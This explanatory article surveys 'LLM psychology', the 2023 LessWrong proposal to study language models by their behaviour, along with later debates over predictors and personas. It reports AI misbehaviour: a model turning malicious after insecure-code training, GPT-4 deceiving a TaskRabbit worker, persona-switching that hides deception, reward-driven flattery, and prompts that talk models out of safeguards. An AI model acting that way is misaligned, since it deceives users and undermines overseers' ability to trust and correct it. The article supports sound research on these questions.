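# LLM psychology: the 2023 LessWrong proposal to study language models through their behavior

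## Where the proposal came from and what it aimed to do

LLM psychology is a proposed way of studying large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers would observe a model's behavior and infer what is going on inside it, much as psychologists do with people and ethologists with animals. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, a software and AI engineer, proposed it in November and December 2023 in a sequence of posts on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in the risks of advanced AI. Pierre Peigné and Nicholas Kees Dupuis each co-signed one of the posts. Feuillade-Montixi presented the approach as a research agenda for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

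### How developers build language models and how researchers study them

A language model starts out as a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which developers train to continue text. In the first phase, pre-training, as Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains on its Alignment Science Blog, the network receives the opening of some document (a book, a news article, a piece of code, a forum conversation) and has to predict what comes next. It works one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step the network assigns a probability to every token it knows, and developers score the predictions with a quantity called the loss:

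loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(token t, given all the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and the sum runs over all of them. The loss is low when the network gave high probability to the tokens that followed, and training adjusts the network's values in small steps to reduce the loss. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or it may produce more questions, because in some texts, such as exam papers, one question follows another.

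Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it further, typically on example conversations in which an assistant replies helpfully and then on ratings of the model's own replies. A chat model still produces text one token at a time, but the text is now mostly an assistant's replies to a user.

None of this shows the developers how the finished model works. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compared this to growing tomatoes, where a gardener can water the plant and weed around it and still have no idea how it works.

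Researchers who want to know more can run an evaluation, a test that measures whether or how often a model shows a specified behavior. They might count how many of 500 programming problems it solves, or what share of requests for dangerous instructions it refuses. Someone has to think of the behavior before testing for it, and the score does not explain it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for explanations by examining a network's internal computations to find the parts that produce a given behavior, such as the internal values that represent a name mentioned earlier in the text. They check their account by altering those values and seeing whether the output changes as expected. Quanta Magazine notes that some of their techniques come from neuroscience, and the comparison with neuroscience first suggested that there could be a corresponding psychology.

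### Shlegeris's call for black-box investigators

In *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models*, Buck Shlegeris (2022) observed that people often describe interpretability as neuroscience for machine learning models. He pointed out that empirical psychology is another way to study the human brain, and he wanted more people to do the analogous thing for language models and work out how they function "just by looking at their behavior". In this black-box approach, the investigator uses a model's inputs and outputs without examining its internal computations. Shlegeris was doing interpretability research himself at the time, at the alignment research organization Redwood Research, and he recommended black-box study as a companion to that work.

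Shlegeris had fairly humble activities in mind. An investigator would spend a lot of time with the models, writing text with their help and learning their quirks and the gaps in their knowledge. The investigator would also run small experiments, such as testing whether a model correctly completes "Grass is green, egg yolk is" or can give the population of San Francisco. Shlegeris thought many of these experiments were worth running on models of several sizes. The investigator would also edit a passage and see how the model's predictions changed, to tell where the model relies on a proxy (a surface cue that usually accompanies the right answer) and where it understands the text more broadly. Finally, the investigator would look for natural-looking text that makes a model do something very strange.

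Shlegeris thought the skill would help in several parts of alignment research, starting with interpretability. He was then working mainly on GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers, and found such a model much easier to investigate when he already had good ideas about which behaviors needed explaining. Someone who had played with it for months could supply those ideas. Redwood would also have liked to consult someone good at writing prompts, which he called fiddly work. Others were trying to build what he called "scary demos", which also takes familiarity with the models. In these demos, present models show small versions of the deception or power-seeking that alignment researchers fear from later ones. Finally, people who knew a model well could devise inputs likely to make it misbehave, and developers could train it not to. Shlegeris would not have relied on this method alone, and one reader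 doubted that it could help at all against a model whose behavior hides its deception.

A reader suggested that would-be investigators test themselves by predicting which tasks in a large benchmark a model could do. Shlegeris replied that such questions might be too hard and too high-level for much of what he cared about. He wanted to know finer details, such as how much less reliably a model repeats a name when the name is 100 tokens back instead of 50. That kind of question has a numerical answer, and an interpretability researcher could look for the mechanism behind it.

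Another reader asked whether knowledge gained this way would carry over from one model to the next. Shlegeris suspected that some of it would. He reasoned that as language models grow, they probably learn the features of language roughly in order of how much each helps predict English, so two models with a similar loss should know roughly the same features. To check this, he suggested running both models on the same text, recording the probability each gives to every correct next token, and plotting one set against the other. He expected a good deal of correlation, and perhaps some informative patterns among the tokens that one model predicted much better. He also expected the methods of investigation to transfer. But he added that he had little idea overall and that it would be very useful to find out.

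A third commenter was less hopeful. Researchers had already done a sizable amount of such work on BERT, an earlier Google language model, and called it "bertology". The commenter valued the methods it produced but thought knowledge of any particular model was probably superfluous, because new models would arrive within months or years and the old findings would not apply to them.

Both men expected the methods to last, but they differed on the findings. Shlegeris's argument covers only what a model learns in pre-training, so it gives much less reason to expect chat models to agree with one another. After pre-training, each developer chooses its own example conversations and ratings, and two models with the same loss on English text can end up with different habits. The worry about expiring knowledge is therefore stronger for chat models, which Feuillade-Montixi mostly went on to study. He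 wrote in his preface that his observations, drawn mainly from ChatGPT, largely applied to other leading models, but he offered no comparison there to support this.

### The sequence of 2023

Shlegeris may also have supplied the name. In a footnote to the preface, Feuillade-Montixi wrote that he believed "model psychology" originated with Shlegeris, whom he had heard use the term in a presentation during SERI MATS 3, the third round of a training program that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors. Shlegeris had used a similar term, "AI psychologist", in the 2022 post. Feuillade-Montixi was a scholar in SERI MATS 3 and did most of the research for the sequence there, according to his introduction to the sequence, which he titled *Large Language Model Psychology*. He thanked Dupuis, who posts as NicholasKees, for mentoring him, and four reviewers, including Peigné and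 Dupuis, for helping him turn 45 pages of "babble" into a series of posts.

Feuillade-Montixi came to the subject from engineering. His forum profile lists work for ARC Evals (now called METR), which tests models for dangerous abilities, and independent red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for OpenAI and Anthropic. He admitted in the preface that he had learned what he knew of psychology and neuroscience from online sources over the previous year.

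Feuillade-Montixi wrote that short preface alone. It appeared on November 7, 2023, according to *AI Psychology*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject. He argued that interpretability by itself might not be sufficient or fast enough for understanding and aligning language models. He called interpretability a bottom-up approach, because it builds from small internal parts toward behavior, and said that alignment research still lacked a top-down counterpart that would start from behavior. He did not claim that the posts that followed were rigorous. He said he wanted the sequence to draw attention to a new approach, suggest avenues for research and get people excited about them.

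Feuillade-Montixi and Peigné published a second post the same day, *The Stochastic Parrot Hypothesis is debatable for the last generation of LLMs*, because they wanted to settle what they were studying before they defined the study. (By "last generation" they meant the latest, roughly GPT-4.) The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper co-written by the computational linguist Emily Bender (Quanta Magazine, 2024). It suggests that a language model only recombines text it has already seen, "without any reference to meaning". If that were all a model did, a psychology of language models would have little to discover beyond the statistics of the training text. So Feuillade-Montixi offered four kinds of evidence that GPT-4 has a world model, an internal representation of how things work and affect one another, but conceded that this was hard to prove definitively.

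Both men are named at the top of that post. According to a credit line, Peigné wrote the details section of the third argument, which concerns the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others, and a part headed as another "weird phenomenon". The rest is in Feuillade-Montixi's voice. Peigné is credited with no other text in the sequence, though he is also credited for his help as a reviewer.

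Feuillade-Montixi had promised to explain what LLM psychology was. In a later post, *Large Language Model Psychology*, which shares its title with the sequence, he first defined "model psychology" as the study of how a language model simulates the behavior of "agentic entities" (roughly, characters that act). In the comments, one reader pointed out that black-box study could cover more than language models. Feuillade-Montixi agreed that "model psychology" was too vague and changed the name to "LLM psychology". The same reader also thought the focus on simulated characters was too narrow, but Feuillade-Montixi kept it because he believed the most interesting questions were there.

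The fullest statement of the proposal was "Studying The Alien Mind", posted on December 5, 2023. LessWrong lists Feuillade-Montixi and Dupuis as its authors, so Dupuis did more than mentor in the sequence. They described LLM psychology more broadly, as building abstract models of LLM cognition by examining behavior. They also viewed language models as something like alien minds, whose complex internal cognition derives from human writing but differs fundamentally from human thought.

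### What the research was meant to find

Feuillade-Montixi and Dupuis said they wanted to go beyond cataloging behavior and infer hidden variables. A hidden variable is something nobody observes directly that would explain a pattern in what people do observe. For example, psychologists cannot measure the capacity of human working memory directly from the brain, so they estimate it from how people's recall fails as a list of items gets longer.

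Feuillade-Montixi gave an example of how this could work for a language model in a comment on another researcher's project. Suppose a model can guess an author's gender from a piece of text. It might pick up the cues in its early layers and pass the result to the rest of the network, in which case the guess would probably affect everything the model writes to that person. Or it might contain a specialized circuit that runs only when someone asks for the author's gender, in which case the guess probably wouldn't affect the rest of its behavior. Feuillade-Montixi proposed comparing a direct question with an indirect one, such as a request for a story whose main character has the same gender as the author of the text. He thought that by observing a model in many carefully built contexts, researchers could quickly narrow many hypotheses about the mechanism to a few credible ones. This is a reasonable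 claim, since behavior can rule out a mechanism that would produce different responses from those observed, but it can't distinguish between mechanisms that would produce the same responses.

Replying to a critic of "Studying The Alien Mind", Feuillade-Montixi said that he mainly wanted to work out quickly how a model's cognition operates and what makes it behave differently from one context to another. After that he would study the influence of training, including how it produces the hidden variables. This second stage connects the proposal to alignment, because developers who knew how training shapes a model's cognition would have a clearer idea of how to train it. He did not think that larger models were getting better in the sense that mattered to him, since their behavior was no easier to understand in light of their training and users could still talk them out of their safeguards.

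The authors contrasted LLM psychology mainly with interpretability and wrote little about evaluations, although evaluators also work from a model's outputs. LLM psychology differs from evaluation because it aims to explain those outputs. An evaluator who finds that a model refuses 90 percent of dangerous requests has finished the job once that figure is reliable. A researcher in LLM psychology would go on to ask what determines which requests the model refuses.

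An explanation is harder to check than a score, however, and a reader of *Large Language Model Psychology* asked Feuillade-Montixi to state his goals and judge his hypotheses by them. The reader had gathered from the parrot post that one goal was to predict what models can do, and so suggested that Feuillade-Montixi take a list of capabilities and predict which ones models would have. He should fix the list before measuring anything, and perhaps before developers had trained or released the model, since early predictions would be the most useful for safety. This is a fair standard for an explanatory program, because a hidden variable proposed after seeing the behavior can be made to fit almost anything, and correctly predicting new cases is what gives people reason to believe in it.

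### Hagendorff's machine psychology

An academic proposal with a very similar name already existed. In *Machine Psychology*, Thilo Hagendorff (2023), working independently of the LessWrong authors, argued that researchers should treat language models as participants in psychology experiments designed for people. He posted the first version on March 24, 2023, more than seven months before Feuillade-Montixi's preface.

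Hagendorff took a behaviorist approach, relating a model's inputs to its outputs without trying to explain what happens in between. He hoped to discover abilities that ordinary benchmarks, with their fixed sets of test questions, fail to detect, and he set rules for designing the prompts. Feuillade-Montixi and Dupuis did want to explain what happens in between. They also distrusted tests borrowed from human psychology without regard for what a language model learned to do in training, and they thought researchers should spend long exploratory sessions with a model before designing any experiment.

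The critic of "Studying The Alien Mind" imagined a study showing that the characters a model simulates share many psychological traits with humans. He said he would react with "big deal, what a waste", since a good enough replica of human writing was bound to have those traits. Feuillade-Montixi found the skepticism understandable and answered that the point was to learn how and why a model reproduces such traits in a given context. Hagendorff's program doesn't need that explanation, because a finding that a model passes or fails a test under stated conditions holds whatever caused the result. Feuillade-Montixi and Dupuis also needed behavior to reveal enough about its causes to tell one explanation from another.

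## What is being studied: the predictor or the personas it produces

A language model's answer can be evidence about the predictor, meaning the trained network, or about the persona, meaning the character whose words the network is producing at that moment. "Studying The Alien Mind" rests on this distinction. Feuillade-Montixi and Dupuis held that a network infers a pattern from the text so far, such as what sort of person is writing, and continues the text to fit. The traits a reader notices in the output belong to that pattern, so the same network will produce quite different traits when the text implies a different pattern.

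### One network with two personalities

Suppose a researcher gives a base model this opening: "Harold, a retired librarian who treasures his quiet evenings, read the statement 'I am the life of the party' and ticked". The researcher then replaces Harold with Bianca, who runs a karaoke bar and hates being alone. A competent model will most likely continue the first text with "disagree" and the second with "agree". Scored as a personality test, the answers would indicate an introvert and an extravert, although the same network produced both answers.

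A simple formula describes what such a test measures:

P(agree | prompt) = Σ P(persona | prompt) × P(agree | persona)

The sum runs over the personas that could be answering. Suppose reserved personas agree with the statement 5 percent of the time and outgoing ones 85 percent. If Harold's prompt makes a reserved persona 90 percent likely, the model agrees with probability 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.85, or 13 percent. If Bianca's prompt makes an outgoing persona 90 percent likely, the probability is 77 percent. The formula is a simplification, since nobody has shown that a network stores a list of personas with probabilities. But it shows why a questionnaire score may reflect the prompt more than the model.

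Leaving out Harold and Bianca doesn't solve the problem, because the format of a text also implies something about who is writing. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a user's turn in a chat. The model continued with the brackets and metadata of a programming notebook, as though the request were a line in such a file, and wrote no poem.

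In 2026, researchers were still studying what questionnaires measure. In *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona*, Yuan (2026) examined how answers to a standard personality questionnaire correlate with one another, a pattern that an overall score hides. The aim was to test whether this pattern belongs to the model or depends on how the researcher frames the task, and Yuan describes it in the title as "frame-dependent".

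### Questionnaires and species-specific tests

Feuillade-Montixi and Dupuis cited an Anthropic study as an example of ignoring the persona. Their description fits *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Ethan Perez and colleagues. Perez and colleagues had language models write 154 sets of test questions and crowdworkers check their quality. Many of the questions present a statement and ask the model whether it would say it. They tested models of different sizes and with different amounts of training on human ratings. As Feuillade-Montixi and Dupuis summarized the results, this training made the model more likely to believe in gun rights, be politically liberal and subscribe to Buddhism, among other religions.

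They objected that a question shapes what the model treats as a typical answer, and that most of its training had nothing to do with answering questions. They added that a clever prompt can give even a chat model almost any character traits, so it makes no sense to study a language model as though it had one coherent personality.

The criticism is only partly fair. Perez and colleagues asked the same questions before and after training, so the wording alone can't explain the difference. Their results support the claim that training changed how models answer questions of this kind, though not the claim that a model believes in gun rights. Perez and colleagues wrote more cautiously of models "expressing" views. They also found that answers depend on the prompt, since larger models tend to repeat back the answer a user seems to prefer. The criticism does apply to anyone who reads the scores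 as a fixed personality, and the obvious remedy is to repeat the questionnaire in several formats and report how much the scores vary.

To explain what they wanted instead, Feuillade-Montixi and Dupuis borrowed an example from the ethologist Frans de Waal. Other primates are excellent at recognizing each other's faces, but scientists once thought humans were uniquely good at face recognition because other primates did so much worse in tests. Those tests mostly used human faces. When de Waal asked a pioneer of the field why, he was told that humans differ so strikingly from one another that a primate unable to tell them apart would surely fail with its own kind too. The researchers had drawn a conclusion about faces in general from how well primates recognized an unfamiliar kind of face.

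A base model can also be tested unfairly. OpenAI tested one, GPT-3, by asking it questions, and a blogger known as nostalgebraist complained that this was like giving an IQ test to a brilliant alien who was blind drunk and playing eight games of chess. If a base model answers badly, it may lack the knowledge, or it may be continuing the text as a careless person would. A "species-specific" test would start from what the model learned to do, by putting the question in a document whose author would plausibly know the answer.

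The argument has less force for chat models. Feuillade-Montixi and Dupuis pointed out that these are still predictors, but after their extra training a direct question is no longer an unfamiliar kind of input. The more serious problem is that a chat model's answer comes from one persona, and a different prompt might bring out another.

### Whether the predictor is a mind

The longest discussion under the post began with Roger Dearnaley, the critic who didn't consider it a discovery to find human traits in an imitation of humans. He accepted the distinction between predictor and persona and wanted to take it further. He thought the word "mind" implied having goals and trying to change one's surroundings to achieve them, and he saw the predictor doing neither. Its closest thing to a goal is predicting the next token accurately, and it does nothing to make that token easier to predict.

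Dearnaley placed the minds in the personas, and thought there were a great many of them, since the same prompt can produce a different one on each run. He found it odd to warn against anthropomorphism here, because developers train the network to imitate human writers. He also thought "alien" was too strong a word for an imperfect copy, and suggested an animatronic doll as a better comparison. He was interested in research into where the copy fails.

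Feuillade-Montixi replied that a predictor could have goals, even if they looked strange to people. A base model's goal is plain, but a chat model's depends on rewards whose effects are hard to trace, and he wanted to study that. He also thought that models trained on their own outputs might begin to influence their surroundings. He answered the point about many minds by saying that a person behaves differently with family and in front of an audience but still has a single mind. When Dearnaley said that personas would match humans, Feuillade-Montixi asked which humans, and in what context. He thought the distinctly inhuman errors were a good reason to study the predictor, because an imitated human would not explain them.

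The comparison with a person in company is weaker than it looks. Dearnaley pointed out that a model can write a scene in which two characters are trying to kill each other, each with beliefs about what the other is thinking. A novelist can do this too, but a novelist also has a life and interests outside the book, and it is disputed whether a predictor has anything comparable. Feuillade-Montixi agreed that "mind" was confusing while so little was known, and said he would use "cognition" for now. But he disagreed that the question was closed, writing that nobody could yet tell whether there were only actors on a stage or also a puppeteer behind them.

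Dearnaley based his case against a puppeteer on how pre-training works. The same kind of network trained on astronomical data would simulate astronomy and have no goals, so he concluded that any goals in a language model's output come from the people in its training text. *Goodbye, Shoggoth*, the post that grew out of the exchange, develops the argument. During pre-training, the network's output never departs from the real document by more than one token, because each new prediction starts from the correct text, so a scheme that needs several steps can't succeed. Dearnaley acknowledged that he was assuming training doesn't produce small goal-directed processes of its own, and he proposed looking for them in a model trained on weather.

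Feuillade-Montixi conceded that it made no sense to speak of a puppeteer in current base models, and admitted that he tended to generalize from chat models. Dearnaley then wrote that he had talked himself into accepting the puppeteer in chat models whose developers had used reinforcement learning. He argued that a model fine-tuned only on example conversations learns what those examples contain, so it will flatter users only if the examples include flattery. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward replies that score well, can instead strengthen any behavior that earns a high score, including tricks nobody intended.

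*Goodbye, Shoggoth* combines Dearnaley's own images of a stage and animatronic dolls with Feuillade-Montixi's image of a puppeteer. The stage is the predictor, which has no aims and produces dolls to suit whatever script it receives. The puppeteer is the common influence behind the personas. To illustrate it, Dearnaley asked readers to imagine that Stephen King had written every one of the assistant's replies in the training examples. The model could still produce many different assistants, but nearly all would be Stephen King characters. Reinforcement learning makes the puppeteer harder to understand, because the network has already learned flattery and false confidence from human writing, and scorers who are fooled by either will reward it.

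The post also gives a good practical reason to distinguish the predictor from the persona. When a model can't identify the right diagnosis, it may still predict that a doctor would know it and sound sure, so it produces a doctor who confidently gives a wrong answer. The persona sounds confident even though the predictor's probabilities are spread over several diagnoses. A researcher who reads only the reply will mistake the persona's confidence for the predictor's.

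Feuillade-Montixi liked the post but thought the doll metaphor made personas seem too solid, since in his experience they keep changing as he observes them. Dearnaley expected a persona to become more clearly defined as the text records more of what it has said and done. They could have tested this by asking a persona the same questions early and late in many long conversations and comparing how much the answers vary.

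Feuillade-Montixi also worried that a fine-tuned model might simulate some Y that in turn simulates the assistant X. Developers choose X, but their training methods don't determine what Y is, and Y might be misaligned.

### A more permanent character

In 2023 both men treated personas mainly as products of the context. *A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology*, which alignment researcher Jan Kulveit posted on LessWrong on December 26, 2024, treats one persona, the character, as more lasting. The surface layer in his model consists of near-reflexive responses to certain words or topics, such as stiff, cautious language when a sensitive subject comes up. The middle layer is the character, a stable set of tendencies that training has built into the network. The deepest layer, the predictive ground, models everything in the text, including the user. A deeper layer can override a shallower one.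 For example, after a very long prompt full of invented conversations in which an assistant behaves badly, the ground layer may continue the bad behavior despite the character.

A reader asked how this differed from the older distinction between a simulator and what it simulates. Kulveit answered that a character like Claude is a very special case, because one network has simulated it so often that the network strongly tends to produce it. The reader doubted that this made the character a separate part of the network, since training might only have made one persona far more probable than the rest. Behavior alone may not show which account is right, because both predict a character that is stable in ordinary use and gives way under enough pressure.

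In Kulveit's layered model, testing the Claude character gives only a lower limit on what the ground layer could support, because developers didn't design the character to display everything the network can do. Kulveit based the layers on long experience talking with language models and wrote the post with Claude's help. He also warned that such frameworks can be self-fulfilling, since a language model will readily act out a description of itself.

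### Anthropic's persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic presented a similar view with more evidence. They proposed that a network learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On their account, users deal mainly with this character, and its traits explain most of what an AI assistant does. They did not claim that the idea was new.

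Some of their evidence concerns what models learn from unusual training. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the requests in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same both times, but someone who sabotages a program unasked is a different character from someone who follows instructions. This is strong evidence that training can change a persona as a whole. Dearnaley also discussed such results in two LessWrong posts in March 2026.

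Marks and colleagues also cited behavior that is hard to explain unless the Assistant is modeled on humans. Claude has written of "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and while running a vending machine business it told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Their remaining evidence is that the same features inside the networks represent traits of both the Assistant and characters in ordinary text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extracted internal patterns for many kinds of character from several models and found that the patterns differed mainly in how close the model was to its default Assistant. This counts against the strongest claim in "Studying The Alien Mind", since chat models do have a personality to study, though a conversation can move them away from it.

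If this account is right, human psychology is a reasonable guide to the Assistant, even if it is a poor guide to the network. Marks and colleagues also applied the account to training. A developer who wants a model to keep its instructions secret could train it to say that it doesn't know what they are, or that it can't reveal them. The first reply is a lie, and rewarding it may produce a character more willing to lie elsewhere. On this question Dearnaley's position is stronger than Feuillade-Montixi's, because treating the persona as an imitated human yields useful predictions.

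Marks and colleagues left open whether the puppeteer has goals of its own, and they set out a range of views. At one end is the shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that internet memes use to depict a network with its own alien aims behind a friendly mask. At the other end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. According to the RLHF Book, a text on training models with human feedback, Dearnaley had once remarked that he took the shoggoth to be "masks all the way down". The writer Gwern objected that masks don't compute, so something beneath them has to do the acting. That is true, but it doesn't show that whatever is beneath the masks has goals.

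In an experiment that bears directly on the dispute, Marks and colleagues wrote a user message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability puzzle if a coin came up heads and a plainly harmful task if it came up tails. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions, the trained model favored the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model gave each side roughly even odds. A pure predictor of coin flips would not do this. The Assistant wasn't speaking at that point, so its preferences had somehow affected text outside its own part. The result could mean that the network has preferences of its own or that the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes.

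The same authors described how a system could deceive people without any dishonest persona. In their example, a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the network to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob when asked about the Olympics. Bob would be telling the truth, so a test of each persona's honesty would find nothing wrong. The switching mechanism would be a very simple puppeteer, and researchers would have to study the predictor to find it.

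Marks and colleagues thought their observations left open how much of an AI assistant's behavior the Assistant character explains. They attributed strange mistakes, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to the network simulating its character imperfectly. This is plausible, but it means that inhuman errors hardly count against their account. They also thought that much more training after the first phase might create goals that belong to no persona. Such training grew substantially during 2025, but they had not noticed their account becoming less useful that year.

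*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, which discusses their post, argues that an AI with a humanlike character would still not develop into a superintelligence as a human would, and so would end up with different values, unless developers designed its training to work exactly as human growth does. On this view, even if the Assistant is humanlike now, developers can't rely on the resemblance once a system changes far beyond anything in its training text.

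### Feuillade-Montixi's landscape

Feuillade-Montixi returned to the subject in 2026 with *The Topology of LLM Behavior*, a post that makes little use of characters. He pictured a conversation as a point moving through a landscape of probabilities. Some continuations, such as being helpful or replying in the user's language, attract the model strongly. In a base model these attractors are weak and short-lived. He guessed that training on example conversations keeps the landscape steady from one token to the next, and that training on ratings adds particular attractors, such as refusals around dangerous subjects. A prompt can either steer around an attractor or change the landscape to weaken it. In a comment on the post, he described telling a model that it would get angrier each time a certain word appeared, then seeing it respond more angrily as he used the word.

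A reader objected that the image was incoherent, since nothing can walk through a landscape that changes at every step. But once trained, a network is a fixed function from any text to a set of probabilities for the next token, so the full landscape, covering all possible texts, never changes. A prompt only moves the conversation to another part of it. This answers the objection but weakens the theory, because finding a way around an attractor and reshaping the landscape become the same operation seen at different scales. Feuillade-Montixi called the boundary between the two blurry and said he was offering a mental image, not a formalism. He wrote that making it rigorous would require defining what counts as a state and what counts as a step between states.

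## How the research was to proceed, and a first demonstration on GPT-4

Feuillade-Montixi and Dupuis wanted researchers to begin with long, open-ended conversations and to run experiments only once they had found something worth testing. They took this sequence from animal research.

### Field study and the laboratory

Feuillade-Montixi and Dupuis used Ivan Pavlov and B. F. Skinner as examples of experimental psychology, and Jane Goodall and Konrad Lorenz as examples of field study. Pavlov and Skinner put animals in tightly controlled surroundings, presented a stimulus and recorded the response. Other people can repeat such experiments, but the researcher learns only about behavior that the apparatus can record. Goodall spent years among wild chimpanzees and discovered that they use tools and wage war. Lorenz distrusted laboratory work, watched geese in their natural surroundings and let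 himself imagine their mental states. Feuillade-Montixi and Dupuis thought that field researchers get far more information from their subjects, but with more personal bias.

The proposal's most telling example is L. David Mech, who studied wolves in the wild for decades. He popularized the idea of the "alpha wolf", which came from earlier research on captive wolves. He later argued against it because wild wolves didn't show the dominance hierarchies seen in captive ones.

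An essay in the magazine Asterisk adds a case in which the test itself was at fault. Gibbons seemed unable to use tools when researchers laid them on the ground, because gibbon hands are suited to swinging through trees and are bad at picking things up. When researchers hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them readily. The essay compares this with adding "Let's think step by step" to a question for GPT-3, which helped it solve word problems it often failed without the phrase. Both academics and amateurs playing with early models found versions of this trick. An evaluator working through a fixed list of questions would have recorded only the failures, so this is good evidence that open-ended interaction can find things that tests miss.

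### The ape-language warning

Close contact with animals has also misled researchers badly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee named Washoe, who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. She seemed to have combined two words to name something new, but researchers in this field recorded the most impressive moments and didn't ask how often such combinations would occur by chance.

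Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, documented every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and its trainers. In the videos, he found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was repeated requests for an orange. Terrace asked whether the chimpanzees had learned only that signing a lot brought food or tickles sooner. Funders withdrew from the field after he published.

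Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar habits in research on whether AI systems "scheme", meaning covertly pursue goals their developers don't want. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hires a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretends to be blind to get the worker to solve a visual puzzle. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to report how often a behavior occurred, include a control condition, state the theory they are testing and be careful with words like "pretend". They accept that anecdotes are useful illustrations, and that early publication is sometimes right when models change every few months.

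This counts against anyone who draws conclusions from conversation alone, but Feuillade-Montixi and Dupuis wanted field study to supply hypotheses for experiments. Researchers who study models have an advantage over the Gardners. A chimpanzee can respond to a glance that nobody writes down, but a model in a text conversation receives only text, so a complete transcript contains every cue. Other people can look for those cues only if the researcher publishes the transcript, and nobody has published the one from the TaskRabbit test.

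The cues can be subtle. Janus, a husband and wife who write about language models under that name, told Asterisk that a user's unspoken idea of what the model is will influence everything the user types, and therefore how the model replies.

### Controlled variation, with a worked example

When a researcher notices interesting behavior, the next step is to save the full text, the model version and the sampling settings, which control how much randomness goes into choosing each token. The researcher then reruns the interaction with one thing changed and sees whether the behavior remains. Feuillade-Montixi and Dupuis imagined a tree of "what if" questions, in which each answer suggests the next change. A large experiment comes last, when the researcher knows which variables to include.

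Shlegeris's question about whether a model repeats a name less reliably after 100 tokens than after 50 makes a good example. The story and numbers are invented. Suppose a researcher is writing a story with a model and asks who left the keys on the bakery counter. The text named Odile 100 tokens earlier, but the model answers "Marguerite", a customer. A single reply may be a fluke, so the researcher saves the session and reruns it several times, and the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Cutting some description so that Odile's name is only 50 tokens back seems to help, but removing Marguerite from the story also seems to help.

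The model may lose track of names over distance, or it may confuse two names, which would happen more often in longer passages because they tend to contain more names. To find out which, the researcher keeps Marguerite in both versions and changes only the amount of description. The model answers correctly in 184 of 200 runs at 50 tokens and 162 of 200 at 100 tokens.

difference = 184/200 − 162/200 = 0.92 − 0.81 = 0.11

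standard error = √(0.92 × 0.08/200 + 0.81 × 0.19/200) ≈ 0.034

The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary if the researcher repeated all 400 runs. The drop of 11 percentage points is more than three times the standard error, and its 95 percent confidence interval is about 4 to 18 points, so chance variation between runs is a poor explanation for it.

But all 400 runs use the same story, so the standard error covers only the randomness in the model's replies to that story, not the differences between stories. The extra 50 tokens might describe something that suits Marguerite better than Odile, in which case the distance isn't what matters.

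The researcher also picked this story because the model had failed in it, and may have tried many other changes first. Suppose someone tries 20 changes that have no effect, and treats as real any result that chance would produce no more than 5 percent of the time. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Even in 20 attempts, chance would be unlikely to produce a difference of three standard errors, though it could easily produce a difference of two.

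The remedy is to write 400 new passages with different names and settings, randomly assign half to each distance, and decide on the comparison before running anything. If the drop appears again, it is evidence about passages of that kind; otherwise, the researcher has evidence only about the original bakery passage.

### What is easier with models, and what isn't

A model whose internal values stay fixed carries nothing over from one run to the next unless someone puts it in the text, so researchers can compare several conditions on the same model. Animal researchers often need several groups for this, because an animal may remember the last trial. Feuillade-Montixi and Dupuis also pointed out that runs are cheap and fast, and that researchers can stage situations too rare or intricate to arrange for an animal. Researchers can compare checkpoints, copies of the network saved at different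 stages of training, to find out when a behavior first appears. They can also train one model with certain examples and another without them, and attribute the difference to those examples.

These advantages depend on access. Feuillade-Montixi and Dupuis wrote that researchers control all the variables, but admitted that a company can change a model behind its interface without warning, or add text to the context that researchers never see. Feuillade-Montixi had already run into this problem with GPT-4. In a footnote to the parrot post, he wrote that a version from around early September 2023 had correctly identified a drawing of a lamp on the first try, but that he couldn't reproduce this with any version then available. Outsiders also had no access to the checkpoints of GPT-4, the model he used most, so only OpenAI had all these advantages when studying it.

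They also admitted that a result may not hold beyond the conditions of the experiment, and suggested that researchers might do better to limit their conclusions to the settings they had tested. One commenter thought this problem was larger than they acknowledged, because findings might depend on the base model, the later training and any hidden instructions together. The same commenter warned that when data is so easy to collect, researchers spend most of their time interpreting it and can easily go on studying their pet theories. This is a fair worry, and the 64 percent chance of a false alarm is a small example of it.

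The ethics were unsettled too. Pavlov operated on his dogs, and Skinner often used deprivation and electric shocks. Feuillade-Montixi and Dupuis wrote in 2023 that no ethical guidelines or laws governed experiments on language models. They warned that if models can suffer, which they didn't claim, the low cost of experiments could lead to suffering on an unprecedented scale.

### Four arguments about GPT-4

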